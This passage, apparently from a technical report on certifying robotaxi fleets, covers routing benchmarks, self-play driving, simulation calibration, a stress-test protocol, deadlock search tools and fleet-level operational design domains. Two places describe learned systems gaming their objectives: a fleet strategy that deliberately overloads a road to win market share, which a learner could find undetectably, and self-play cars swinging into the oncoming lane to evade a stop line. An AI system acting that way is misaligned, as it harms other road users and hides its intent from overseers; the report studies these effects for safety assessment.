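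The user also sets the automated cars' objective, which can range from shortening everyone's trips to lengthening those of human drivers. In an example from Cologne, 40 of 100 drivers switched to automated cars that aimed to lengthen human drivers' trips. Those who switched arrived sooner, and the remaining human drivers took longer. In Manhattan, automated cars were faster than human drivers under every objective tested, but their advantage shrank when their share of traffic rose from 12.5% to 20%. An operator's results with a small fleet could therefore make its routing look better than it would be with a larger one. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, switched a third of the drivers to automated cars and also found that the effect on everyone else varied greatly with the objective.

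In *URB*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) turned the method into the Urban Routing Benchmark, which covers Ingolstadt in Germany and 28 areas around Paris. The benchmark applies reinforcement learning to route choice, as Flow, an open-source project from 2018, had done for traffic control. The main test used three networks in which 40% of the cars were automated, and these cars trained for 6,000 simulated days.

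The next table compares their average trip times, in minutes, with those of all drivers before the change. The simple rule is to always take the route that would be fastest on empty streets.

| Network | Drivers | Before | Best learned algorithm | Simple rule | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Arnoult | 222 | 3.15 | 3.12 (QMIX) | 3.01 | 3.58 |
| Provins | 523 | 2.80 | 2.92 (IPPO) | 2.76 | 3.04 |
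| Ingolstadt | 1,035 | 4.21 | 4.55 (QMIX) | 4.37 | 4.81 |

These results are the best of three runs. Learned routing beat the human drivers only in the smallest town, and in only two of three runs. A rule that ignores traffic beat every learned algorithm on all three networks. Most of the delay fell on the automated cars, so an operator would notice it and probably go back to a simpler method.

A later study, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026), also simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and automated 40% of them, but reached a different result. The automated cars' trips became 3.7% shorter and the human drivers' trips 1.7% longer, and the average over all vehicles improved by 0.5%. The study used a different learning algorithm and 10,000 training days. Its automated cars received an estimate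 of each route's travel time, and its human drivers chose with some randomness instead of always taking the route they expected to be fastest. Any of these differences could explain why the automated cars gained in one study and lost in the other, so a certifier could not safely generalize from either study alone.

The 2026 study also tested penalising each automated car for the delay it caused others, which accounts for the difference between Wardrop's two states. To measure that delay, the researchers reran the same day without the car and compared everyone's travel times. With a small weight on the penalty, the human drivers' loss fell from 1.7% to 1.1%, and the automated cars still gained 3.8%. Doubling the weight cut the automated cars' gain by 1.3 percentage points. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (Psarou and Gaweł, 2025) had found that a similar penalty also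 shortens the long training periods.

The method requires more than four million extra simulations for 414 cars and 10,000 days. Applying it to only some cars reduces the computation but treats passengers unequally. When the researchers penalised only the tenth of the automated cars with the most influence on traffic, those cars ended up 0.2% slower than before automation, while the rest became 4.2% faster.

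All these effects are small. A loss of 1.7% on a four-minute trip is about four seconds, and none of the results from real street maps resemble gridlock. But the benchmark simulates only half an hour of morning traffic, so it is unlikely to show a collapse that takes hours to develop.

### Competing operators and empty cars

An operator might even profit from making traffic unpredictable. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026) simulates 200 drivers who choose each day between driving themselves and joining an automated fleet. Each car takes one of two identical roads, where the trip lasts 5(1 + (*q*/100)²) minutes when *q* cars use the road. With 100 cars on each road, every trip takes 10 minutes. If a fleet shifts the split to 120 and 80, trips take 12.2 and 8.2 minutes, and the average rises to 10.6.

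Every morning, the fleet randomly picks a road to overload and reserves the other, faster road for the customers most likely to leave. People who drive themselves cannot know which road to take, so more join the fleet. With one fleet, this strategy won more customers than routing for the shortest average trip, but with two fleets the results were mixed. Jamróz and colleagues suggest also rewarding operators for shorter trips across the whole city, a change that made the random strategies less attractive.

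The researchers wrote this strategy themselves, and the setting is artificial because the operators earn a share of traffic taxes for each user. But a learning system could plausibly find the same strategy if its operator rewarded it for market share, and no one could then detect the intention by reading the code.

Empty driving is a more immediate concern. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) cites evidence that existing on-demand services can worsen congestion because their cars travel so far without passengers. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their Californian miles empty, so each mile with a passenger requires almost two miles of driving. If one in ten of the invented district's 9,000 hourly trips moved from a private car to such a robotaxi, the extra driving would raise the load on the streets to roughly that of 9,900 trips an hour. The gap between the stable level and the tipping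 point would shrink from 32 percentage points to 10. This estimate is pessimistic because some of the empty miles would lie outside the district and private cars also circle looking for parking.

Simulating a whole fleet requires modelling dispatch and congestion together. *Multistage Contextual Optimization for Vehicle Repositioning* (2026) does this for 262 New York taxi zones grouped into eight regions. The simulation runs from 6 am to 9 pm, and customers give up after waiting 5 to 10 minutes. Every five minutes, the dispatch policy sets how many cars go to customers and how many move empty to another region. The speed in each region depends on the number of vehicles there, including the fleet's own, so cars sent to wait for customers slow down other traffic. Because the model uses a single speed for each region, it cannot represent a blocked junction and is better suited to studying empty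 travel than stopped cars.

### Driving habits that nobody programmed

Driving policies can also produce collective behaviour that nobody programmed. In *self-play*, a program practises against copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained this way for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without any recordings of human driving. The simulator, GIGAFLOW, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. The policy outperformed earlier systems in recorded real-world situations with human drivers. The paper reports that in simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

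Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed the same approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and examined the resulting driving habits closely. They rewarded cars for reaching waypoints, keeping to the lane and moving forward. They penalised collisions, harsh movements and crossing red lights, but not driving over the line at a stop sign.

The cars nevertheless learned to stop at stop signs when another vehicle was approaching. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 cases in which a car broke the stop-sign rule in CARLA. In 62% of them, the car did not need to give way. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign, and in 14% it drove on dangerously. The cars had picked up a rough habit of yielding from learning to avoid crashes, without any rule about who goes first.

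The cars also learned some unwanted behaviours. At red lights, some swung into the oncoming lane to get round the stop line, because the line in the training simulator covered only the lane entering the junction. In 17% of the test scenarios, a car became permanently blocked. Sometimes this happened when it pulled out to pass another vehicle and met an oncoming one. Both braked and stayed stopped, much like the cars in the Waymo standoff in San Francisco.

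The training setup may help explain this. Each practice session placed 32 cars in a square 200 metres wide and lasted at most 40 seconds, so training never included a jam that took minutes to build. GIGAFLOW's policy, also trained by self-play, had no blocked cars on the same routes and scored far higher overall, so self-play does not always lead to blocking. But these routes tested one car among scripted vehicles. According to Sisask and colleagues, GIGAFLOW's long test among copies counted collisions and cars leaving the road as incidents. A standoff without contact would therefore not have interrupted the 17.5 years.

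### How far to trust a simulation

An error of a quarter of a second in the gap that human drivers are assumed to keep could change a fleet's result from a pass to a failure. Suppose that cars 5 metres long travel at 50 km/h, and each driver keeps a gap of 2 metres plus the distance covered in *T* seconds. At speed *v* in metres per second, one lane carries *v*/(7 + *vT*) cars a second. That is about 1,800 an hour if *T* is 1.5 seconds, and 10% fewer if *T* is 1.72. In the invented district, losing slightly more than 10% of capacity was enough to remove the stable level.

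Engineers *calibrate* such values, adjusting them until the simulated flows and speeds match measured ones. Ordinary days provide plenty of data, but mostly about streets with spare capacity, so a simulator that matches those days can still be wrong about what happens when queues reach the next junction. Data from disrupted days are scarce, and one event can fit several explanations. For example, Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the power cut could have come from frequent requests with quick answers or from fewer requests with slow ones.

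Route choice is even harder to calibrate. Psarou and colleagues (2025) list what their experiment leaves out: traffic accidents, changes in departure time and destination, people's inconsistent choices, and the full range of feasible routes across a city, which may number as many as 10^40. Akman and colleagues wanted a richer model of human drivers for the Urban Routing Benchmark but dropped it because many settings made traffic unstable. The simpler model is reasonable for comparing algorithms but worrying for certification, because an assessor needs to find any instability.

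Simulators also have features that hide jams. By default, SUMO removes a vehicle that has been stuck for five minutes and puts it back further along its route. This keeps a long simulation running, but it dissolves deadlocks that would persist on a real street. An assessor should turn the feature off or count every removal as a failure.

Agents that train together can learn to depend on how the others behave. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that planners trained by self-play almost never caused a collision with copies of themselves but did worse in traffic that followed a standard car-following rule. The difference remained after 100 billion training steps. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies may drive unlike people and fail to coordinate with them. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) addresses this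 by adding a small amount of human driving data to the training.

Cars in a robotaxi fleet will meet copies of themselves on the road, so it is worth testing them among copies in simulation. But all the copies could share the simulator's mistakes. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW trained only on synthetic maps, and *SHRED* (2026) notes that it used one type of motion model for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. GIGAFLOW did vary how strongly individual vehicles could steer and accelerate. Similarly, Sisask and colleagues found that their cars made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training included random variations of up to 10% in both. A fleet trained without such variation could perform well in its own simulator but have all its cars fail at once on the road.

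The simulated operator may differ from the real one as well. Researchers write their own dispatch policies, which lack the special cases that accumulate in commercial software. The honking in the parking lot came from one such special case, and no published fleet model would have contained it. The best available solution is to connect the operator's own dispatch and routing programs to the simulator, so that they manage simulated cars and requests. This requires the operator's cooperation, and the assessor has to confirm that the version tested is the one the fleet uses.

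### A protocol for a stress simulation

An assessor could test a fleet against a shared shock in eight steps.

1. **State the claim before the first run.** For example: if the traffic lights in a district fail at 5.30 pm on a weekday, the probability that the fleet delays a fire engine by more than two minutes is below 5%.
2. **Build a baseline.** Calibrate the simulator on some days and check it on others, including at least one badly disrupted day.
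3. **Connect the operator's software.** Use its real dispatch and routing programs. Take the rules for stopping and asking for help, the number of remote staff and their answer times from operating records.
4. **Choose the shocks.** Work from the list of things the cars share: a power cut, the loss of the mobile network, a faulty map update. Add a surge in demand, such as the end of a concert. Vary the time and place.
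5. **Vary the number of cars.** Run the district with no robotaxis, with today's fleet, with next year's planned fleet and with twice that many. Where there are no robotaxis, let human drivers make the passengers' trips.
6. **Repeat each case.** Draw new trips and new driver behaviour for every run, and fix the number of runs in advance.
7. **Change the doubtful assumptions.** Repeat the whole set with longer and shorter gaps between cars, and with more and fewer drivers who change route. Require a pass under every plausible combination.
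8. **Find the breaking point.** Add cars or lengthen the shock until the fleet fails, and report how far that point is from normal operation.

A power cut causes jams even without robotaxis, so each run with the fleet should have a matching run without it that uses the same trips and the same drivers' habits. The difference in the fire engine's travel time between the two is the delay caused by the fleet, and a run fails if that delay exceeds two minutes.

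As with clean outages, the number of runs needed depends on the confidence interval. If 59 runs produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure probability is below 5%. However, a good fleet can fail this standard because of one unlucky run. Allowing a few failures in a longer series keeps the same limit and makes a good fleet less likely to fail.

| Failures allowed | Runs required | Chance of passing if the true failure probability is 1% |
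|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

In every row, a fleet whose true failure probability is 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing. If its operator could run the series of 59 runs three times and submit the best result, the chance of passing would be 14%, so the assessor should see every attempt.

The computing time is manageable. Akman and colleagues note that simulating a real-size city once can take hours. At three hours each, 153 runs would take about 19 days on one processor, or half a day on 40. Testing four fleet sizes against five shocks would require twenty such sets of runs, and repeating them under the changed assumptions in step 7 would multiply the total again.

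### How much a pass would prove

A pass supports the claim that if this shock happens, this version of the software, with this many cars in this district, will probably not delay a fire engine by more than two minutes. To turn that into a yearly risk, the assessor needs to know how often the shock occurs. For example, two such power cuts a year and a failure probability below 5% would mean less than one failure in ten years on average. The simulation cannot show how often the shock occurs, and it provides no information about shocks that nobody put on the list.

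Another limitation of the confidence interval is that it measures only the randomness within one model. If the model underestimates how often cars ask for help at dark traffic lights, all 153 runs contain that error, and another thousand runs would not remove it. Step 7 reduces this problem only for assumptions that the assessor thinks to vary.

A failed run is often more useful than a passed one because engineers can replay it, find the junction where the problem began and check whether real cars behave that way. Some failures will come from faults in the simulator. The others give the operator something specific to fix or the regulator a reason to limit the number of cars.

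Real disruptions are the best check on the simulator. The assessor can record the simulator's predictions in advance, then enter the actual time, area and number of cars after the next power cut. If the simulator predicts 100 stopped cars but 500 actually stopped, the fleet's earlier passes in simulation should no longer count.

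## Scenario tests and the limits of where a fleet may operate

A scenario test is much smaller than a simulation of a whole city. It puts a few vehicles at one junction or on one stretch of road, usually for a minute or less, so a tester can run more than a thousand in a day. Testers derive the scenarios from the operational design domain (ODD), which defines where and when the cars may drive. If the ODD leaves out a condition, such as fifty robotaxis on one street, the tests will probably leave it out too.

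### From a description to a test

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A *functional scenario* describes events in plain words, such as "two cars approach a crossroads from opposite directions, and one turns left across the other's path." A *logical scenario* adds parameters and their ranges, such as approach speeds of 20 to 50 km/h and arrival times up to five seconds apart. A *concrete scenario*, the only kind a simulator can run, gives every parameter a single value, such as speeds of 32 and 27 km/h and arrivals 0.4 seconds apart.

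The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets out how to specify an operational design domain (ODD). Its companion, ISO 34502, provides a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. Under ISO 34503, testers start by analysing the ODD to create a set of scenarios. The ODD supplies the conditions, such as a wet crossroads at night, and each scenario adds what the road users do there.

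*Coverage* is the share of possible scenarios that the tests have sampled. It is always tiny when every combination is counted. A logical scenario with ten parameters and ten values for each has ten billion concrete versions, which would take about 19,000 years to test at a minute each. Testers therefore use weaker measures, such as whether the tests include every pair of values at least once, which takes fewer than 200 tests in this example. Those tests would catch a fault that needs rain and darkness together, but could easily miss a deadlock that needs two particular routes and two particular start times.

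A typical scenario tests one vehicle while the others follow a script or a simple rule. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a collision that this kind of test can miss. An automated car avoids a scripted car on a conflicting path, but when the same driving software controls both cars, with the same starting points and destinations, they collide. Each car changes its path in response to the other, which a scripted car never does.

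### Copies of the same software

In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues put a copy of the same program in every car so that they could tell who was to blame for a collision. If a scripted car runs into the back of the tested car, testers learn nothing about the tested software. If every car runs that software, at least one copy must have made a mistake when two of them collide.

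DoppelTest, a tool built by Huai and colleagues, runs several copies of Baidu's Apollo driving system and gives each one the exact positions of the others. A genetic algorithm keeps the scenarios that come closest to a violation and varies them to produce new ones. DoppelTest found 123 violations, which the researchers traced to eight types of bug. Apollo's developers accepted a fix for one type.

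Cavaleri and colleagues built EVITA, a tool that looks for interactions instead of violations. It counts an interaction when a car changes its planned path and a nearby vehicle, traffic light or sign probably explains the change. The search favours scenarios with many different interactions and few cars. On Apollo, EVITA produced 53 collisions of 14 types, while DoppelTest, which looks for crashes directly, produced 30 of 4 types.

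Neither tool counts a deadlock as a failure. EVITA checks for collisions, speeding and violations at traffic lights and stop signs. Two cars that stop and wait for each other break none of these rules, so the test runs to its time limit without recording a fault. On the motorway and suburban maps that limit is 20 seconds, which is too short to distinguish a deadlock from ordinary hesitation.

### How STCLocker searches for deadlocks

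*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for scenarios in which the cars deadlock. It starts with a few scenarios, runs a variation of one, checks for deadlock and scores how close the cars came to it. If they came closer than in the scenario it was based on, the tool keeps the variation as a starting point for others. The search runs for two hours.

**Detecting a deadlock.** The tool cannot read a car's intentions from the driving software, so it infers them from movement. It records that car A is waiting for car B if two conditions hold:

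1. A has moved at less than about 0.01 metres per second for five seconds.
2. The path that A seemed to be following before it stopped overlaps with B's predicted path in both space and time.

The tool predicts the paths with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from past positions. It then draws the wait-for graph and looks for a closed loop. A car waiting at a red light satisfies the first condition but usually not the second.

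**Scoring near misses.** Most scenarios produce no deadlock, so the search needs a way to tell which ones came close. One score measures how often the cars' paths cross:

φ(space) = 1 − (number of crossing points)/(number of path segments).

The tool ignores cars following each other in the same lane, because the one in front has no reason to wait. A second score looks at each place where two paths cross and adds the gap between the cars' arrival times, in seconds, to their speeds there, in metres per second:

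|*t*₁ − *t*₂| + *v*₁ + *v*₂.

Two cars that each travel at 5 m/s and arrive four seconds apart score 14 (4 + 5 + 5). If they arrive together at 1 m/s, they score 2 (0 + 1 + 1). Adding seconds to metres per second has no physical meaning, but the score falls as the cars get closer to stopping in the same place at the same time. The tool scales the scenario's lowest score to between 0 and 1 and averages it with φ(space), so a lower average means the scenario is closer to deadlock.

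When the tool changes a scenario, it usually adjusts start times first. If car A reaches a crossing point six seconds after car B, the tool starts A three seconds earlier and B three seconds later, so that both should arrive together. A car cannot start before the scenario begins, so the adjustment is sometimes smaller.

If no paths cross, there is nothing to synchronise, so the tool changes the routes instead. It tries several random pairs of start point and destination for a new car and adds the car with the pair whose path crosses the others most. If the scenario already has about six automated cars, the tool removes some first. A high score also makes a change of routes more likely, which keeps the search from spending two hours adjusting cars that barely meet.

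### What the search found

Cheng and colleagues tested two research systems, Roach and OpenCDA, in the CARLA simulator. Roach learned to drive by reinforcement learning, while OpenCDA consists of separate modules, with rules that let cars communicate and cooperate. The cars drove at a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. The researchers compared their method with randomly generated scenarios and an adapted version of DoppelTest's search. All three methods used the same deadlock detector, and people then reviewed recordings of what it had flagged. The table gives totals across the four locations, averaged over five runs.

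| System | Search method | Deadlocks flagged | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

STCLocker flagged 188.2 deadlocks across the two systems, and DoppelTest flagged 58.8. People confirmed 94.6 of STCLocker's reports, about half, and 34.2 of DoppelTest's. Counting only confirmed deadlocks reduces STCLocker's lead from 3.2 times as many to 2.8 times as many, which is still large. A cruder detector that only timed how long cars stood still did worse, with people confirming 46% of its reports on Roach and 20% on OpenCDA.

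DoppelTest looks for dangerous encounters between copies of the same software, but on Roach its search was no better than random choice at finding deadlocks. A certifier therefore cannot assume that a thorough search for collisions also covers deadlocks.

In one confirmed case, two OpenCDA cars were merging on a motorway. The second slowed to join a group led by the first, while the first slowed to avoid the second, until both stopped. Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's cooperation rules generalise poorly, and conclude from the flagged cases that Roach cooperates better. The confirmed cases from STCLocker do not support that conclusion, since the two systems are almost level at 46.4 and 48.2. The random scenarios support it better, with 5.4 confirmed deadlocks for Roach and 21.8 for OpenCDA.

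The random scenarios also give the best idea of how common deadlock is. Each takes nearly a minute, so two hours in each of the four places allow about 500 scenarios per system. Roughly 1% of them ended in a confirmed deadlock for Roach and 4% for OpenCDA. STCLocker's scenarios take slightly longer, and about 12% of them ended in a confirmed deadlock for each system. None of these percentages applies to real streets, where cars do not start at random places a few seconds apart. To estimate a real rate, a tester would have to know how often cars meet in each of the ways tested and weight the results accordingly, as Liu and colleagues did for crashes.

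The method has other gaps that matter for a fleet. Its wait-for graph includes only automated cars, so it cannot detect a loop that contains a human driver. The simulator gives each car perfect information about its surroundings, so the tests leave out sensing errors. The five-second threshold is also very short, and some flagged cars may have started moving again soon afterwards. The researchers therefore had to review the recordings.

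An assessor could adapt the method to a commercial fleet by connecting the operator's own driving software and letting each scenario continue for several minutes. The assessor could then measure how long the cars took to free themselves and how often they needed remote help. Every deadlock found would also provide a test for the next software update. The assessor should search again around the old scenario's values rather than only rerun it exactly, because the update might just have moved the deadlock to a slightly different arrival time.

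### Why carmakers have other priorities

For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at one established car company about research on testing. STCLocker was among the 17 papers they discussed. The practitioners considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority, but thought STCLocker might become more relevant with large numbers of automated vehicles.

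This feedback came from a workshop and was not a formal ranking of deadlocks against collisions. The review also reports ratings of 12 open questions about testing. Four practitioners proposed the questions, and five practitioners, one of whom had helped write them, scored them from 1 to 5. Two questions about *end-to-end* systems, in which one learned model replaces separate modules, scored highest at 4.4. A question about how much testing is enough for driving among several interacting agents tied for the lowest score at 2.8.

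This order makes sense for a company that sells cars to individuals, because its cars rarely meet in large numbers and each has a driver who can resolve a standoff by reversing. An operator of 1,000 driverless cars in one city has neither advantage. The review is therefore weak evidence of what robotaxi companies test, but it suggests that methods developed for private cars will not cover deadlock unless someone asks for deadlock tests.

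### What an ODD describes

ISO 34503 divides the conditions in an ODD into three groups. *Scenery* includes roads, junctions, signs and temporary structures. *Environmental conditions* include weather, dust and smoke, lighting and connectivity. *Dynamic elements* are other road users and the vehicle itself. BSI PAS 1883, an earlier British specification, uses the same three groups.

These lists name conditions without setting limits for any particular system. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) argues that both standards therefore misuse the term ODD for a list of possible operating conditions. The list becomes an ODD when a developer adds limits, such as "rain up to 5 millimetres an hour" or "no roundabouts with more than two lanes".

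The developer also has to decide how to treat conditions that the ODD does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes the two options in OpenODD, a machine-readable format for ODDs. Restrictive mode excludes any unlisted condition, while permissive mode includes it. If an ODD lists working traffic lights but does not mention dark ones, a power cut that turns the lights off puts the car outside a restrictive ODD but leaves it inside a permissive one. The developer may not have considered power cuts in either case.

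While driving, the car has to compare current conditions with the limits of its ODD. It can look up the road type on its map, estimate rain and visibility from its sensors, check the time and measure the delay on its data connection. If the ODD is written in a formal language, a program can make the comparison. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) proposes the same kind of check for simulated scenarios, to ensure that a test stays within the ODD it is meant to cover. ISO 34503 does not set requirements for monitoring.

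### Conditions that one car cannot measure

ISO uses the term *current operational domain* for the conditions that exist now "in the immediate vicinity" of the automated driving system. That definition covers rain or a missing lane marking, but not most of the conditions that make a fleet fail collectively, because those are not visible from one car.

A car at a dark traffic light can detect that the light is out and that its request for help has gone unanswered for a minute. But it has no information on whether three or 300 other lights are out, how many of the operator's cars are waiting at them, or whether 200 other requests are ahead of its own.

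The standard's list has no heading for the number of cars from the same fleet or the number of remote staff. It does include connectivity, and its headings for other road users and scenery can cover crowds and traffic lights. The standard also requires the format to be extensible, so an operator can add fleet conditions. But a connectivity limit for one car does not limit how many cars may lose their connection at once. To enforce a fleet-wide limit, the operator's server has to count the disconnected cars and have a rule for what to do when the limit is reached.

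### A specimen ODD for a fleet

A hypothetical operator runs 1,000 cars in a city with 500 traffic lights, with 24 remote assistants on duty. As in the earlier queue model, an assistant takes half a minute to answer a request, and a car normally asks for help once per hour of driving. This keeps about a third of the assistants busy. In an area with dark traffic lights, each car asks for help once every three minutes of driving.

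With 80 cars in such an area, the assistants are busy 79% of the time. At about 117 cars they are busy all the time, and a queue of stopped cars starts to grow. If the cars are spread evenly over the city, 40 dark lights affect about 80 cars, so 40 is a reasonable hard limit. The early limit of 15 lights corresponds to about 30 cars, which would keep half the assistants busy.

The next table adds limits for other conditions. Apart from the limits for dark lights, these numbers are only illustrations, and an operator would have to set its own by simulation and measurement.

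| Condition | Early limit and action | Hard limit and action |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet's cars on one block, in one direction | 4: routing sends further cars another way | 6: dispatch moves pickups elsewhere and removes empty cars |
| Share of assistants busy over two minutes | 60%: call in more staff and keep parked cars parked | 80%: start no new trips and park empty cars |
| Cars in one district with no data connection for 30 seconds | 20: send no more cars into the district | 50: connected cars leave, and disconnected cars go to stopping places stored on board |
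| Dark traffic lights at the same time | 15: start no trips into the area | 40: empty cars in the area park, and occupied cars finish their trips at its edge |
| Crowds | An event with 5,000 visitors: move pickups to surrounding streets | People in the road at two junctions: close the area to the fleet |
| Reserved stopping places in a district | 1.2 per car: send no more empty cars there | 1 per car: let a car enter only when another leaves |

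The limit on cars per block comes from the length of the street. A stopped car takes up about 7 metres including the gap in front, so an 80-metre block has room for about 11 cars in each lane. Six stopped robotaxis would fill just over half of a lane, which a citywide limit would not prevent.

The assistants' workload needs to be averaged over a short period because the queue can grow to most of its final size within ten minutes. A half-hour average would still look normal after hundreds of cars had stopped.

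The actions need checking as carefully as the limits, because they can also cause a jam. If dispatch orders 80 cars to leave an area together, they may all take the same street or queue outside the same depot. The server should give them different destinations and stagger their departures. It should also wait until conditions have stayed below the early limit for perhaps 15 minutes before it lets cars return in small groups. Otherwise the cars will return as soon as the assistants are less busy, overload them and have to leave again.

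Limits like these are useful to a certifier because they can be tested. An assessor can feed the operator's server a false report of 40 dark lights and check whether it takes the listed action. The assessor could also use operating records to check how often the fleet exceeded each limit and how quickly the server responded. A regulator with the power to restrict a fleet could make the limits conditions of the fleet's permit.

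### When every car leaves the ODD together

When a single car reaches the edge of its ODD, ISO 34503 requires the system to hand over to a person who is ready to drive or begin a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to a stop in a minimal risk condition (summarised in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). A robotaxi has no driver on board, so it usually has to stop.

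When a thousand cars have the same operational design domain (ODD), they can all reach its limits within minutes of one another. A sudden storm might exceed the rain limit across the city, or a power cut might shut off the traffic lights in a whole district. Each car then correctly follows its safety rule and stops, but all of them stopping at once is a common-cause failure.

Finding somewhere to stop is also harder when many cars need to do so at once. A single car can often find a space at the kerb. If 300 cars in a district look at the same time and there are only 100 spaces, about 200 will have to stop in traffic or keep driving outside their ODD. A test of one car's manoeuvre would not reveal this shortage because the car would find a free space every time. The shortage is why the specimen includes a limit on reserved stopping places.

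Stopping in the lane may not be safe even for one car. Brettin and colleagues cite their earlier simulations of a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line. The manoeuvre could be unsafe under their assumptions about the driver behind. They distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state because the lowest risk available at a given moment can still be unacceptable.

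Remote help is a weak fallback for a car outside its ODD. Brettin and colleagues give the example of an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and asks a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection then deteriorates, the operator cannot control the car properly, and the automated system may not be able to stop it safely because it was not designed for those conditions. They consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection, and propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated on-board system can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

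Their proposal concerns one vehicle, but it extends naturally to a fleet. An operator could send cars into a district only if all of them could reach acceptable stopping places at the same time without help from the server or remote staff. Each car would need to store its own stopping place on board and update it as it moves, because a server cannot assign places after the network has failed. The car would also need a route there that avoids the other cars' routes as far as possible.

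How early the cars must leave depends on how fast they can clear the streets. If 300 cars need to leave a district and 20 a minute can reach their places, the fleet needs 15 minutes. A storm moving at 40 km/h covers 10 kilometres in that time, so dispatch should act while the storm is still at least 10 kilometres away rather than wait for the cars' own rain sensors, which would detect it too late.

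The operator can also give cars slightly different limits. Suppose the software is safe in rain up to 5 millimetres an hour. The operator could spread the cars' limits between 3 and 5, so a storm that took 20 minutes to strengthen from 3 to 5 would remove about 15 of the 300 cars a minute. Some cars would stop working before they needed to. No car may have a limit above 5, even if that would spread out the departures more.

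Neither method helps with a power cut, because it gives no warning. The only good solution is to include power cuts in the ODD for at least as long as the cars need to reach a stopping place. Until then, a car should be able to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out, slowly and without asking for help. The tests must then cover these crossings, even if the operator never intends to carry passengers during a power cut.

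### Scenarios nobody thought of

A common objection is that a catalogue of scenarios contains only what its writers imagined. Collective failures seem especially likely to be missed, since engineers know much less about how fleets behave than about how single cars do. ISO 34503 acknowledges that, in practice, no ODD will cover everything a car may encounter where it operates. Practitioners in the industry review listed the infinite number of possible scenarios among their open questions. Song and colleagues looked for research on how to argue that testing of end-to-end systems is complete, and found one relevant paper among 159.

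Automated search partly removes the need for testers to imagine each dangerous scenario in advance. In STCLocker, the researchers specified an outcome, a closed loop of waiting cars, and the search found circumstances that produced it, such as two cars stopping on a motorway because one was trying to join the other. But a search can change only the parameters it is given. If it varies only routes and start times, it will not discover what happens when the traffic lights fail.

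It also helps to list effects instead of causes. Nobody can list everything that might stop 200 cars at once, but there are fewer effects on the fleet to list. The cars might stop, lose contact with the server, receive wrong information or all head for the same place. An assessor can test each effect at several scales without knowing its cause. A test of "200 cars suddenly need remote help" before the San Francisco power cut would have been useful even without any mention of traffic lights. This approach can miss details that depend on the cause. For example, cars that stop because traffic lights are dark stop at junctions, while a faulty update could stop them anywhere.

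A restrictive ODD excludes anything unforeseen, but this does not completely solve the problem. A car can only react to a condition it recognises, and it may not recognise one its designers never considered. If cars do recognise the condition and it affects the whole city, they all leave the ODD at the same time. The strictest ODD for each car could therefore produce the most simultaneous stops. An operator that tightens the limits for individual cars should recalculate how many stopping places the fleet needs.

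Records of past events can show roughly how incomplete the catalogue is. The *Good–Turing estimate*, a statistical method, estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If an operator has examined 400 stops of single cars and 12 kinds have occurred only once, that chance is about 12/400, or 3%, so the catalogue for single cars is fairly complete. If the same operator has had eight collective stops and five kinds have occurred only once, the estimate is 5/8, or 63%. Eight events are too few for a precise figure, and the method assumes that conditions stay the same, although the fleet is growing and its software is changing. Even so, an operator with these numbers could not credibly claim that its catalogue covered most collective failures.

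## Experiments with real vehicles in traffic

Experiments with real cars can reveal effects that no scenario or simulation included, because the drivers, brakes and sensors behave as they normally do. Such experiments are expensive, and the best-known ones concern how cars follow one another along a lane. They provide little evidence about junctions, routes or remote assistance, but they show that vehicles can together cause a jam even when each one drives acceptably.

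### A jam with nothing in the way

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama's team in Japan put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres long and had the drivers aim for a steady 30 km/h. The track had no junctions, lane changes or obstacles. According to the press report *An accident?* (2008), tiny fluctuations set off a chain reaction that caused a jam. Some cars briefly stopped, and the jam travelled backwards round the track, as jams do on motorways. The jam formed only because the track was crowded, with one car every 10.5 metres. At a low enough density, such fluctuations die out.

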